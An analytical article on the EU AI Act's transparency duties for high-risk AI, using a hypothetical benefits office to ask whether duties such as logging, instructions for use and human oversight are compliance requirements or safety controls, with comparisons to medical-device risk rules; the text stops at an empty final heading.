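# Transparency duties for high-risk AI: compliance requirement or safety control?

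## What the law requires of high-risk AI, and from when

Transparency duties for high-risk AI are legal obligations to make information about an AI system available to the people who use it, supervise it or are affected by its decisions. The best-known set is in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies and public bodies to write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, supply instructions, enter systems in a database and explain certain decisions to the people concerned.

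Transparency duties can be read as compliance requirements or as safety controls. An organisation meets a compliance requirement by showing that it did what was prescribed, which lets outsiders check the system and makes someone answerable for it. A safety control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, and that someone can test for that effect. A company could meet the compliance requirement without reducing harm, for example by filing flawless documents about a system that keeps refusing benefits to people who qualify for them.

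### Two routes into the high-risk category

A high-risk AI system is one that the law places under special duties because its use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's page on *Article 6* of the EU AI Act lists two ways a system can fall into this category.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk through EU product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or its failure must endanger people or property.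 A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would be dangerous. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct regime and left it to the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements for AI.

The other route is the list of uses in *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Point 5(a) lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

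A listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office buys an AI system that reads applications for income support and recommends whether to grant each one. The office handles 10,000 applications a month. For 500 of them, the system wrongly recommends refusing someone who qualifies or paying someone who does not. A caseworker sees each recommendation and makes the decision.

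This system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a nearly identical system that assesses unemployment benefit claims and makes recommendations to a case handler. A tool that only translated the applications would qualify for the exemption. The office's system is still high-risk with a caseworker involved. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, human involvement does not affect classification because it cannot change what the system is for. The Commission's consultation on the draft was open until 23 July 2026.

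### Who owes what to whom

The Act divides responsibility by role. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definitions in its marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the software vendor is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. An office that built its own system would be both.

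Two further roles belong to individuals. The overseer (shorthand here for a longer phrase in the Act) is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system in use, and can disregard, override or stop it. In this case, the overseer is the caseworker. An affected person is someone the system helps to make a decision about, in this case the applicant.

| Duty | Who owes it | What they provide or record | Who receives it |
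|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Vendor | Evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements | National authorities, and an outside assessment body where the law calls for one |
| Logs (Art. 12) | Vendor builds the function; office keeps the logs | An automatic record of events while the system runs | The office, and authorities that ask for it |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Vendor | Purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, how to read outputs and logs | The office |
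| Oversight design (Art. 14) | Vendor | Tools and measures for understanding, overriding and stopping the system | The caseworker, through the office |
| Deployer duties (Art. 26) | Office | Notice that the system is in use; reports of risks and serious incidents | Applicants get the notice; the vendor and the authority get the reports |
| Rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Office | Who may suffer harm, what harm, and what the office will do about it | The market surveillance authority |
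| Database registration (Art. 49) | Vendor and office | An entry for the system and an entry for its use | The EU database, most of it public |
| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86) | Office | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | An applicant whom the decision harms |

Most of this information never reaches the applicant. The vendor's file goes to authorities, and the vendor's instructions go to the office. Under the Act, the applicant gets a notice that a high-risk system is involved and, after an adverse decision, a right to an explanation. According to the Commission's page on *Article 86*, that right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and only where no other EU law already provides it.

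The office learns more. According to the Commission's page for *Article 13*, the instructions must give the level of accuracy that testing showed and the circumstances that may change it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. So the office should know roughly how often the system errs. But it cannot tell from a 5 per cent error rate which 500 applications the system got wrong. *Article 14* leaves finding them to the overseer, and requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks.

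The office also has duties beyond passing information on. According to the Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules) and suspend use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights as well as death and injury.

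The office must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover: the process in which the system will be used, the period and frequency of use, the groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the oversight arrangements, and the measures to be taken if a risk materialises, including complaint mechanisms. The office sends the results to the authority. Since the 2026 amendments, it may reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires.

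Public and private deployers differ most in their registration duties. According to the Commission's page on *Article 49*, the vendor registers itself and its system, and a public authority then registers its use of that system. A bank using a credit-scoring system would not have to register its use. If the public authority finds that the vendor has not registered the system, the authority must not use it.

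Regulation 2026/1744 lightened several of these burdens without removing them. Smaller firms may submit technical documentation on a simplified form. A separate "AI literacy" duty had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. It now requires them only to take measures that support such understanding. The regulation kept the stricter rule on the overseer's competence.

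### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The special duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Neither set applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline, and set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
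| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. It says that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The law firm Cooley similarly explains that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmarks were finished.

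If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the system's type and model, so it extends to later copies if the design is unchanged. A bank could therefore use an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without coming under these rules. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

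The 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities seems to cover only those on the market before the rules began to apply, because the date appears in a paragraph about such systems. Cooley presents it as a new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Separate treatment is not new either, since a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, written before the amendments, already gave public-authority systems their own date. On the narrower reading, if the office's system first enters service in early 2027 and its design stays the same, the office and the vendor have until August 2030. If it first enters service in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day.

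The amendment does not settle when registration and the right to an explanation take effect. It moved the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. Registration is in Section 5 of that chapter and the right to an explanation is in another chapter, so on a literal reading both kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems is in Section 1, so neither duty probably has much practical effect before December 2027.

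The Commission's original proposal, of November 2025, would have freed providers from registering systems that they had themselves judged exempt under Article 6(3). Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this and kept a simplified form of registration. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirm that exempt systems must still appear there. The simplified form no longer includes the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, so outsiders can see which exemption a provider relies on but not the reasoning. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

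### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. A system must be "sufficiently transparent", for example, and the provider has to turn that into screens, files and test reports. Harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show directly that its system meets the legal requirements.

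A standard would matter to the benefits office because no outside body has to inspect the system before it goes into service. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment. The vendor of a benefits system assesses the system itself and declares that it conforms. A standard would give the vendor, and any authority that later reviews the file, the same criteria for judging conformity.

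The most relevant documents are prEN 18228, on risk management, and Part 1 of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and a draft confers no presumption of conformity. A vendor can design to the drafts now, but the final versions may differ. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which have a similar legal effect.

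### Labelling duties and South Korea's law

Article 50 of the Act sets separate transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, while deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties were not part of the long postponement. According to the law firm Cobalt, they have applied since 2 August 2026, although generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. A chatbot that gives the office's opening hours on its website would fall under Article 50 alone. The system that assesses applications to the office falls under the high-risk rules, and disclosing that it is AI would satisfy very few of them.

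South Korea's comparable law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, roughly equivalent to the EU's high-risk category, to manage risks, provide explanations, arrange human supervision and keep documentation. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

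## Transparency, interpretability, auditability, accountability and oversight told apart

Debates about the duties in the AI Act rely on five terms that people often use as near-synonyms: transparency, interpretability, auditability, accountability and human oversight. Having one does not guarantee having another. The five differ in what information someone provides, who receives it, when, and what the recipient can then do.

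Transparency means that a given recipient can get information about a system in a form they can use. It is the broadest of the five ideas and depends on the recipient, since a test report that is clear to a statistician may mean nothing to someone applying for income support. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. Most caseworkers could follow a short list of eligibility rules, but few people could follow a large neural network. The network's vendor may therefore add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model has run.

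Auditability means that there is enough evidence for an independent party to check a system against stated criteria. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Human oversight means that people supervise a system during use and can change what happens.

In the benefits office, the four questions have these answers:

| Notion | Information | Recipient | Timing | What the recipient can do |
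|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Any facts about the system | Authority, office, caseworker or applicant, depending on the duty | Before, during or after use | Learn the facts |
| Interpretability | Why the system recommended a refusal | Whoever examines the recommendation | Whenever they examine it | Judge whether the reasons are sound |
| Auditability | Logs, test results, model versions | An independent auditor or an authority | Usually after the system has run | Check the system against a law or standard |
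| Accountability | The office's reasons for acting as it did | A court, ombudsman or regulator | After the decision | Question the office, judge it and impose consequences |
| Human oversight | The recommendation, and anything that helps to assess it | The caseworker | Before the decision takes effect | Accept or override the recommendation, or stop the system |

### Terms the AI Act leaves undefined

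The Act defines "provider" and "deployer" but not "transparency". *Transparency and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2025), a legal article, argues that this omission creates uncertainty about what the transparency duty covers and how to carry it out. The Act's list of definitions also leaves out interpretability, auditability, accountability and human oversight.

The EU AI Act's preamble offers a partial substitute in *Recital 27*, which recalls seven non-binding principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019. Transparency, accountability and human oversight are separate principles on that list. As quoted on the reference page *Transparency Obligations*, the recital describes transparency as traceability and explainability, plus telling people that they are dealing with AI, deployers what the system can and cannot do, and affected persons what their rights are. A vendor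 could inform one of these groups well and another badly.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Recital 72* adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and to evaluate it. This makes clear who the transparency is for (in the example, the office) but not how much the office has to understand.

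Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the Act exposes companies to liability by using transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably. They quote Article 13 from the 2021 draft, but their criticism also fits the adopted text. In the current version reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions for use must cover information "relevant to explain" an output and, as a separate item, information that enables deployers to "interpret" it. The article does not set out how the two differ.

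The EU AI Act specifies human oversight in more detail. Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, and Recital 73 describes the goal, which is that people should be able to oversee how a system functions, ensure that it is used as intended, and address its effects throughout its life.

### Accountability as a relationship

The most useful account of accountability for this subject comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it narrowly enough to establish whether a given official or agency is accountable. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

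The consequences can be informal. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting people redress. Some consequence must be possible, though, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. It supplies material for the explanation but none of the other elements on the list. If the benefits office publishes its 5 per cent error rate on its website, anyone can read the figure, but the office has not had to justify it to anybody. A tribunal hearing an applicant's challenge to a refusal, however, can ask why the caseworker followed the recommendation, find the refusal unlawful and order the office to pay.

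In Bovens's definition, the actor is a person or an organisation that must explain its own conduct. Explaining why the model gave an application a low score therefore covers only part of what the tribunal needs. The office also has to explain why it bought the system, what it knew about the errors and how it instructed its staff. The concept of reviewability in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) similarly calls for information about the whole decision process, including how people developed, deployed and used the system.

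Bovens calls accountability retrospective because actors account for what they have already done. He adds that it also concerns prevention, since an official who expects questions later may take more care now.

### Four cases

A vendor could publish all of its source code without making its system transparent to applicants, most of whom cannot read code. Even experts can miss serious flaws in public code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw introduced in 2011 into OpenSSL, software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. Thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with the public code regularly, yet nobody identified the flaw for two and a half years. Publishing the code may have helped someone find the flaw eventually, but it did not guarantee that anyone had checked the code properly.

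Suppose the office drops its AI system and publishes a rule that gives married women half the income support that married men receive. The rule would be unlawful discrimination even though every applicant could understand it and an auditor could confirm that the office applied it correctly in all 10,000 cases that month. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out more generally that a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not show whether the specification is lawful or good policy. An auditor would catch the problem only if the audit criteria included equality law. Publication would make the rule easier to challenge, but someone would still have to bring the challenge before a body with the power to strike down the rule.

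An opaque model can also be auditable. If the office's system were a neural network that nobody could interpret, but it logged every application, recommendation, model version and final decision, an auditor could draw 400 records at random, check them against the eligibility rules and expect to find about 20 wrong recommendations. The auditor could also compare error rates between groups. Neither check would reveal why the network erred. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of online advertising with the same limitation. It showed that changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements the user saw, but it could not identify the mechanism. Logs can still help explain some errors. PANELFIT, a European research project on data ethics, notes that documenting data and processes makes it possible to identify why a decision was wrong, for example because someone had entered the wrong income.

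Finally, an overseer may have the power to override a system but lack the information to use it well. Suppose the caseworker sees only the word "refuse" or "grant" and may override it. She knows that about 500 of the month's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, so she overrides 500 at random. On average, 25 of those recommendations were wrong and 475 were right. If every override reverses the outcome, the office now makes about 950 wrong decisions instead of 500.

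### Informing an auditor and informing an operator

Auditability and accountability both depend on sending information to an outside body, usually after the event. Human oversight depends on an operator receiving information while the system is in use. Article 14, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties oversight to that period. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, so it is more naturally seen as a safety control, and records for an outside body as a compliance requirement.

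The vendor's 200-page test report might describe the test data, the method and the 5 per cent error rate. An inspector can use it to check whether the vendor tested the system properly and reported the result honestly. But the same report gives almost no help to a caseworker deciding an application, because an overall error rate does not show which recommendations are wrong.

The reverse can also happen. A warning might appear on her screen that the income on the form differs from the tax records, and she can immediately look up the correct figure. But if the system does not save the warning, an auditor a year later cannot tell whether she saw it, and the office cannot show a tribunal whether she followed or ignored it. According to the European Commission's text of Article 14, the vendor may build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the office to carry out, so the two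 would have to agree on who keeps the record.

The same logs can serve either purpose, depending on who reads them and when. If an inspector reads them after twelve months and finds that most wrong refusals concern self-employed people, the refusal letters have long since gone out. If the office runs the same analysis every week, it can tell caseworkers to check self-employed applicants' income by hand. The Act allows for this use, since Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

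Turning the law into a checklist can easily blur this distinction. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, map the Act's requirements to checks that an assessor can perform. Under human oversight they list manual override and supervision by operators, but also audit trails, which they describe as tamper-evident logs for traceability. An assessor could confirm that the logs exist without learning whether any caseworker can spot a wrong recommendation.

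### Criticisms of transparency as an ideal

Some scholars doubt that making a system visible does much to control it, regardless of who observes it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) traces the reasoning behind many calls for transparency and lists ten ways it can fail. According to that reasoning, observing a system produces insight, and insight produces the knowledge people need to govern it.

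Several of the ten apply directly to the benefits office. Exposure changes little if the organisation can withstand it and nobody has the power to make it act. An organisation can also bury an important fact by releasing so much material that readers miss it. Disclosure to individuals leaves each applicant to find the information, understand it and decide what it means. Even the full code, training data and test data describe a system at one moment and may be out of date after the next update.

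Ananny and Crawford's deeper objection is that an algorithmic system is a network of people, institutions, code and data, so looking inside the software is looking in the wrong place. They argue for looking across the whole network. In the office, that would mean studying the model, how many applications each caseworker handles, and whether managers discourage overrides. They show by conceptual argument that visibility can fail to produce control, but they don't estimate how often it does.

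Kroll and colleagues address a narrower proposal, disclosing source code. They argue that disclosure is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. It is insufficient partly because code is hard to read. With machine learning, the code may reveal only the learning method, because the rule that decides cases comes from the data. An applicant also cannot tell from published code whether the office used it in her case. She cannot detect discrimination from her own result alone, because that requires comparing many people's results. Applicants who benefit from an error have little reason to report it.

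Disclosure is often unnecessary because other techniques can show whether a decision followed the rule. One is a cryptographic commitment. Before taking applications, the office uses a mathematical function to turn the file containing its decision rule into a short string of data, and publishes the string. Nobody can reconstruct the rule from the string, and the office cannot in practice find a different file that matches it. If an applicant later sues, the office gives the court the file and a key. The court can then verify that the file contains the original rule and rerun the application to see whether the result is the same. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the office prove that it had followed the committed rule without revealing the rule.

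These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the office fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. An unfair rule would pass these checks if it met both conditions. The office has to design the system for these checks from the start, which is one of the article's main recommendations.

The criticism of code disclosure gives reason to doubt that applicants can police the system themselves once they have information about it. It is only a weak objection to the AI Act, which does not require vendors to publish their code.

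### Fitting the information to the recipient

Defenders of transparency can accept most of these criticisms and reply that they apply to indiscriminate disclosure. Information can go to people who can use it, in a form that suits them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience, which makes the choice of audience part of the duty.

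In *High-risk AI transparency*, Söderlund (2025) builds on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's idea of qualified transparency, under which expert bodies get full access to a system but must keep what they learn confidential. This avoids giving trade secrets to competitors or helping people game the system. Söderlund argues that the AI Act applies this idea by giving oversight bodies broad powers to obtain information under a duty of confidentiality.

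Söderlund also separates legal opacity from technical opacity. Trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements create legal opacity, which can make even a simple decision tree a black box to outsiders. Technical opacity comes from the complexity of the model, which even its developers may not understand. Confidential access can remove legal opacity, but an inspector with every file may still not understand why a neural network refused someone. Söderlund sees practical limits too. National authorities have a great deal to supervise, and providers of high-risk systems mostly carry out their own conformity assessments, so the vendor's file could go unread unless an authority asks for it.

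Information for a caseworker has to be prepared differently from information for an inspector. An inspector can spend weeks on the vendor's file and ask for more, but a caseworker needs information relevant to the application in front of her, in time to use it before the decision goes out.

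## What makes a duty a safety control

The same duty can be both a compliance requirement and a safety control. Compliance depends on proof that an organisation did what the duty requires, but the duty is a safety control only if it reduces harm in a way that someone can test.

### A test for safety controls

One can test whether a duty is a safety control by asking whether fewer people would be harmed if everyone complied with it perfectly, how compliance would prevent that harm, and whether the reduction could be measured.

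Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to give the provider's contact details. The benefits system gets 500 of its 10,000 monthly recommendations wrong whether or not the vendor prints these details correctly. The details may help the office report a fault, but only after someone has found it by other means. This duty is a compliance requirement that makes other measures easier to carry out.

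The duty to state the system's tested accuracy can reduce harm more directly. An office that compares two vendors' instructions may choose a system with a 3 per cent error rate over one with a 5 per cent error rate, and so avoid 200 wrong recommendations a month. But if the office has already bought the less accurate system and its staff carry on as before, disclosing the error rate doesn't prevent any errors. The duty reduces harm only if someone who can change what the office does receives the information and acts on it.

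A feature's effect is easiest to measure when the office can switch the feature on and off, as it can with the on-screen warning about income that differs from the tax records. Suppose that, for one month, the office shows the warning to a random half of its caseworkers, who handle 5,000 applications and make 180 wrong decisions. The other half handle 5,000 applications without the warning and make 240 wrong decisions. Both totals include cases in which a caseworker changed a correct recommendation to a wrong one, so the difference of 60 estimates the warning's net effect.

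Other harms are harder to count. Some people may stop applying for benefits after a refusal they don't understand, and the office has no record of the applications they don't submit. A duty that could plausibly reduce harm may work even if nobody has measured its effect, but calling it a safety control is then a prediction.

A measure can also have drawbacks for safety. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) notes that making a model simple enough for people to interpret typically reduces its accuracy. If an interpretable model made 600 errors a month and an opaque one made 500, caseworkers would have to catch 100 more errors with the interpretable model to leave applicants no worse off.

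### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops a harm from happening, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control limits or repairs it. Several duties that apply to the benefits office could work in one of these ways:

| Duty | Route to less harm | Type of control | What the office could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the tested accuracy | The office chooses a better system or restricts its use | Preventive | Wrong decisions before and after the change |
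| Design for oversight, for example with an on-screen warning | The caseworker corrects the error before deciding | Preventive | Wrong decisions with and without the warning |
| Keep logs | Staff find a pattern of errors and act on it | Detective | Time from the first error to its discovery |
| Suspend a system that presents a risk | The office stops acting on its recommendations | Corrective | Wrong decisions before and after suspension |
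| Explain an adverse decision | The applicant challenges a wrong refusal | Corrective | Share of wrong refusals reversed, and how quickly |

A detective control reduces harm only if someone acts on what it reveals, and it reduces more harm the sooner they act. Suppose the system starts wrongly refusing 40 self-employed applicants a month. If the office reviews its logs once a year, up to 480 people may lose income support before anyone notices the pattern, compared with about 10 if it reviews them weekly. An inspector who checks only that the office keeps its logs for the required six months would approve either review schedule.

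The duty to suspend a risky system is both a compliance requirement and a safety control. The office can prove that it complied by recording when it switched the system off. Switching it off also stops the system's errors from reaching applicants, although applicants may wait longer and caseworkers will make some mistakes of their own.

### Design first, then protection, then information

Product safety law ranks measures by how far a manufacturer should rely on them. The EU's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) required manufacturers first to eliminate or reduce risks through safe design and construction. They then had to add protection measures where appropriate, including alarms, for risks they could not eliminate. Finally, they had to inform users of the risks that remained despite the protection.

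In the benefits office, the vendor could apply the same hierarchy to errors about self-employed applicants. It could first retrain the model on better data to reduce these errors. It could then make the system withhold a recommendation whenever the stated income and the tax records disagree, so that a caseworker must examine the application. Last, it could write in the instructions that the system is less accurate for self-employed people.

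The order makes sense because the later measures rely more on what people do. A better model helps every applicant, even when the caseworker is tired. A sentence in the instructions helps only if she reads it, remembers it when the right application arrives, and acts correctly. If each of these happens 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three happen about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the sentence would prevent about 43 of 200 errors left after the design and protection steps.

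Information still has a place in the hierarchy because the manufacturer cannot do everything itself. Schnurr points out that an AI system's risks typically materialise during use, and that the deployer is usually the first to see a failure. Some measures are also available only to the deployer. For example, the vendor cannot decide how many applications each caseworker handles, but it can tell the office how long a proper check takes.

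### The dispute over medical devices

Medical device regulators have already argued over whether a manufacturer may count user information as risk reduction. The argument concerned ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. Its 2007 edition listed "information for safety" as the third option for controlling a risk, after safe design and protective measures.

The European Commission formally objected to the use of several harmonised standards in November 2010, including the European version of ISO 14971, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Two years later, CEN, a European standardisation organisation, published a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), numbered EN ISO 14971:2012. It left the international text unchanged but added annexes listing seven ways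 in which that text deviated from the EU's device directives.

The seventh deviation concerned user information. The 1993 directive, CEN reasoned, required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, which are by definition the risks that remain after control measures. CEN concluded that telling users about these risks could not reduce them further, so manufacturers must not attribute "any additional risk reduction" to the information they give users.

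The certification body LRQA explains that a manufacturer should not lower a risk score if the only control it has added is a label or a warning in the instructions. Suppose a manufacturer scores the risk that a nurse sets the wrong dose on a pump at 4 for probability and 5 for severity, which gives 20. If it then prints a warning on the pump, the score stays at 20. The manufacturer still had to provide the warning, because another of the seven points required it to apply all the control options unless an additional one would not improve safety.

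The 2012 rule is only limited evidence that information doesn't work as a safety control. CEN based its argument on the wording of the directive and offered no data on whether users follow warnings. The rule does show that the law can make a manufacturer provide information without counting that information as reducing risk.

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group disputed the rule. Notified bodies are the outside organisations that assess devices before sale, and several of them wrote the 2014 paper with industry associations. They distinguished between two kinds of information:

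- Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid in order to prevent a hazardous situation. The manufacturer may count it as a risk control.
- Disclosure of residual risk tells users what danger remains. The manufacturer may not claim that this makes harm less likely.

The working group included employees of device makers such as Philips and Siemens, which stood to gain from a looser rule, and the Commission did not accept the paper. But the paper was also stricter on manufacturers in one respect, because its list of questions for auditors included whether the manufacturer had shown that its information for safety was effective.

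EU law later adopted a similar distinction. The Medical Devices Regulation (EU, 2017) kept the three steps in an express "order of priority" but rewrote the last one. Manufacturers must now provide information for safety (warnings, precautions and contra-indications) and, where appropriate, train users. A separate sentence requires them to inform users of any residual risks, so the argument from the 1993 wording no longer works.

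BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards and certification organisation, reflects the change. A questioner noted that BSI had consistently said that user information could not reduce risk. BSI replied that information on proper use may reduce, for example, the probability of a use error, but that manufacturers should be cautious and justify the claim. It added that warnings about residual risk could not reduce that risk, and that information might not be enough as the only control.

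The 2019 European edition of the standard initially had no annexes comparing it with EU law. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* reports that a December 2021 amendment added annexes tied to the newer regulations. According to the consultancy Critical Catalyst's *Amendment to the European Standard for Risk Management of Medical Devices*, these annexes contain no deviations, so they include no equivalent of the 2012 ban. International guidance from ISO (2020) has an annex on "Information for safety and information on residual risk", which keeps the two ideas separate.

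The distinction is useful for AI too. A vendor who states that "the system is wrong in about 5 per cent of cases" is disclosing a residual risk, while an instruction such as "if the applicant is self-employed, check the tax records by hand before refusing" is information for safety. By the notified bodies' standard, the vendor could claim a reduction in risk only for the instruction, and would have to show that caseworkers who receive it make fewer wrong decisions.

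### Information as a risk measure in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. Paragraph 5, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, lists three kinds of measure that closely resemble the steps in device law. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also provide the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train deployers.

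The AI Act's paragraph lacks the words "in the following order of priority", which appear in the Medical Devices Regulation. It still ranks the measures in part, because a vendor that could feasibly fix its model must do so and cannot print a warning instead. But it does not expressly make information the last resort.

Article 9(3) supports treating information as a safety measure. It limits Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by providing "adequate technical information". This implies that information can mitigate a risk, whereas CEN concluded the opposite about medical devices in 2012.

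The AI Act is less precise than device law about which information has this effect. Paragraph 5 refers to all the information Article 13 requires, from the vendor's contact details to the circumstances in which the system may endanger people's rights. The list therefore does not help the vendor separate instructions that prevent errors from facts that only describe them.

Article 9 also does not expressly require anyone to test the information. Providers must test the AI system to identify the best risk measures, using metrics and thresholds set beforehand. They must also consider the knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have. A provider could measure its model's error rate thoroughly without checking whether caseworkers who read the instructions make fewer mistakes. If it then counted the instructions towards an acceptable level of residual risk, it would be assuming that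 they reduce mistakes.

### Compliance in Article 13, prevention in Article 14

Article 13(1) supports both readings of transparency. Its first sentence, on helping deployers use outputs appropriately, points towards safety, because appropriate use could plausibly lead to fewer wrong decisions. The next sentence supports the compliance reading. In the European Commission's text, it requires the type and degree of transparency to be appropriate "with a view to achieving compliance" with the obligations of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter.

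That sentence seems to make transparency a matter of compliance. By that standard, the vendor's instructions are transparent enough if they let the office meet its legal duties, even if 500 recommendations a month are still wrong. But the duties in Section 3 include appointing competent overseers, monitoring the system and suspending it if it presents a risk, so information that helps the office comply may also help it protect applicants.

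In the European Commission's text, Article 14(2) says human oversight aims to prevent risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include transparency. The caseworker is therefore meant to catch errors that remain after the vendor has designed the system well and informed the office about it.

Article 14 also requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables the caseworker to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and interpret its output. On this wording, oversight is the safety control, and it depends partly on information. The article sets out the aims of oversight, but empirical evidence is needed to show whether caseworkers actually prevent harm.

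Supporters of the compliance reading can also point to how authorities would enforce Article 13. Its third paragraph lists what the instructions must contain, and an inspector can compare a manual with that list in an afternoon. The inspector would need something like the month-long trial of the on-screen warning to find out whether the manual prevented any wrong refusals. A vendor also knows in advance how to satisfy a list but cannot know how many errors a distant office will make.

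Schnurr makes the fullest case for reading Article 13 as a safety control. He argues that the provider knows things about the system that the deployer does not, and that Article 13 addresses this gap to support effective risk mitigation. He also cites the Act's preamble, which describes the high-risk requirements as necessary to mitigate risks effectively. But he accepts that Article 13's transparency duties also serve compliance.

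VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German technology association, calls oversight under Article 14 "a mandatory risk control". That fits the wording of Article 14 well, but it does not make every sentence in the instructions a control.

### Counting the requirements

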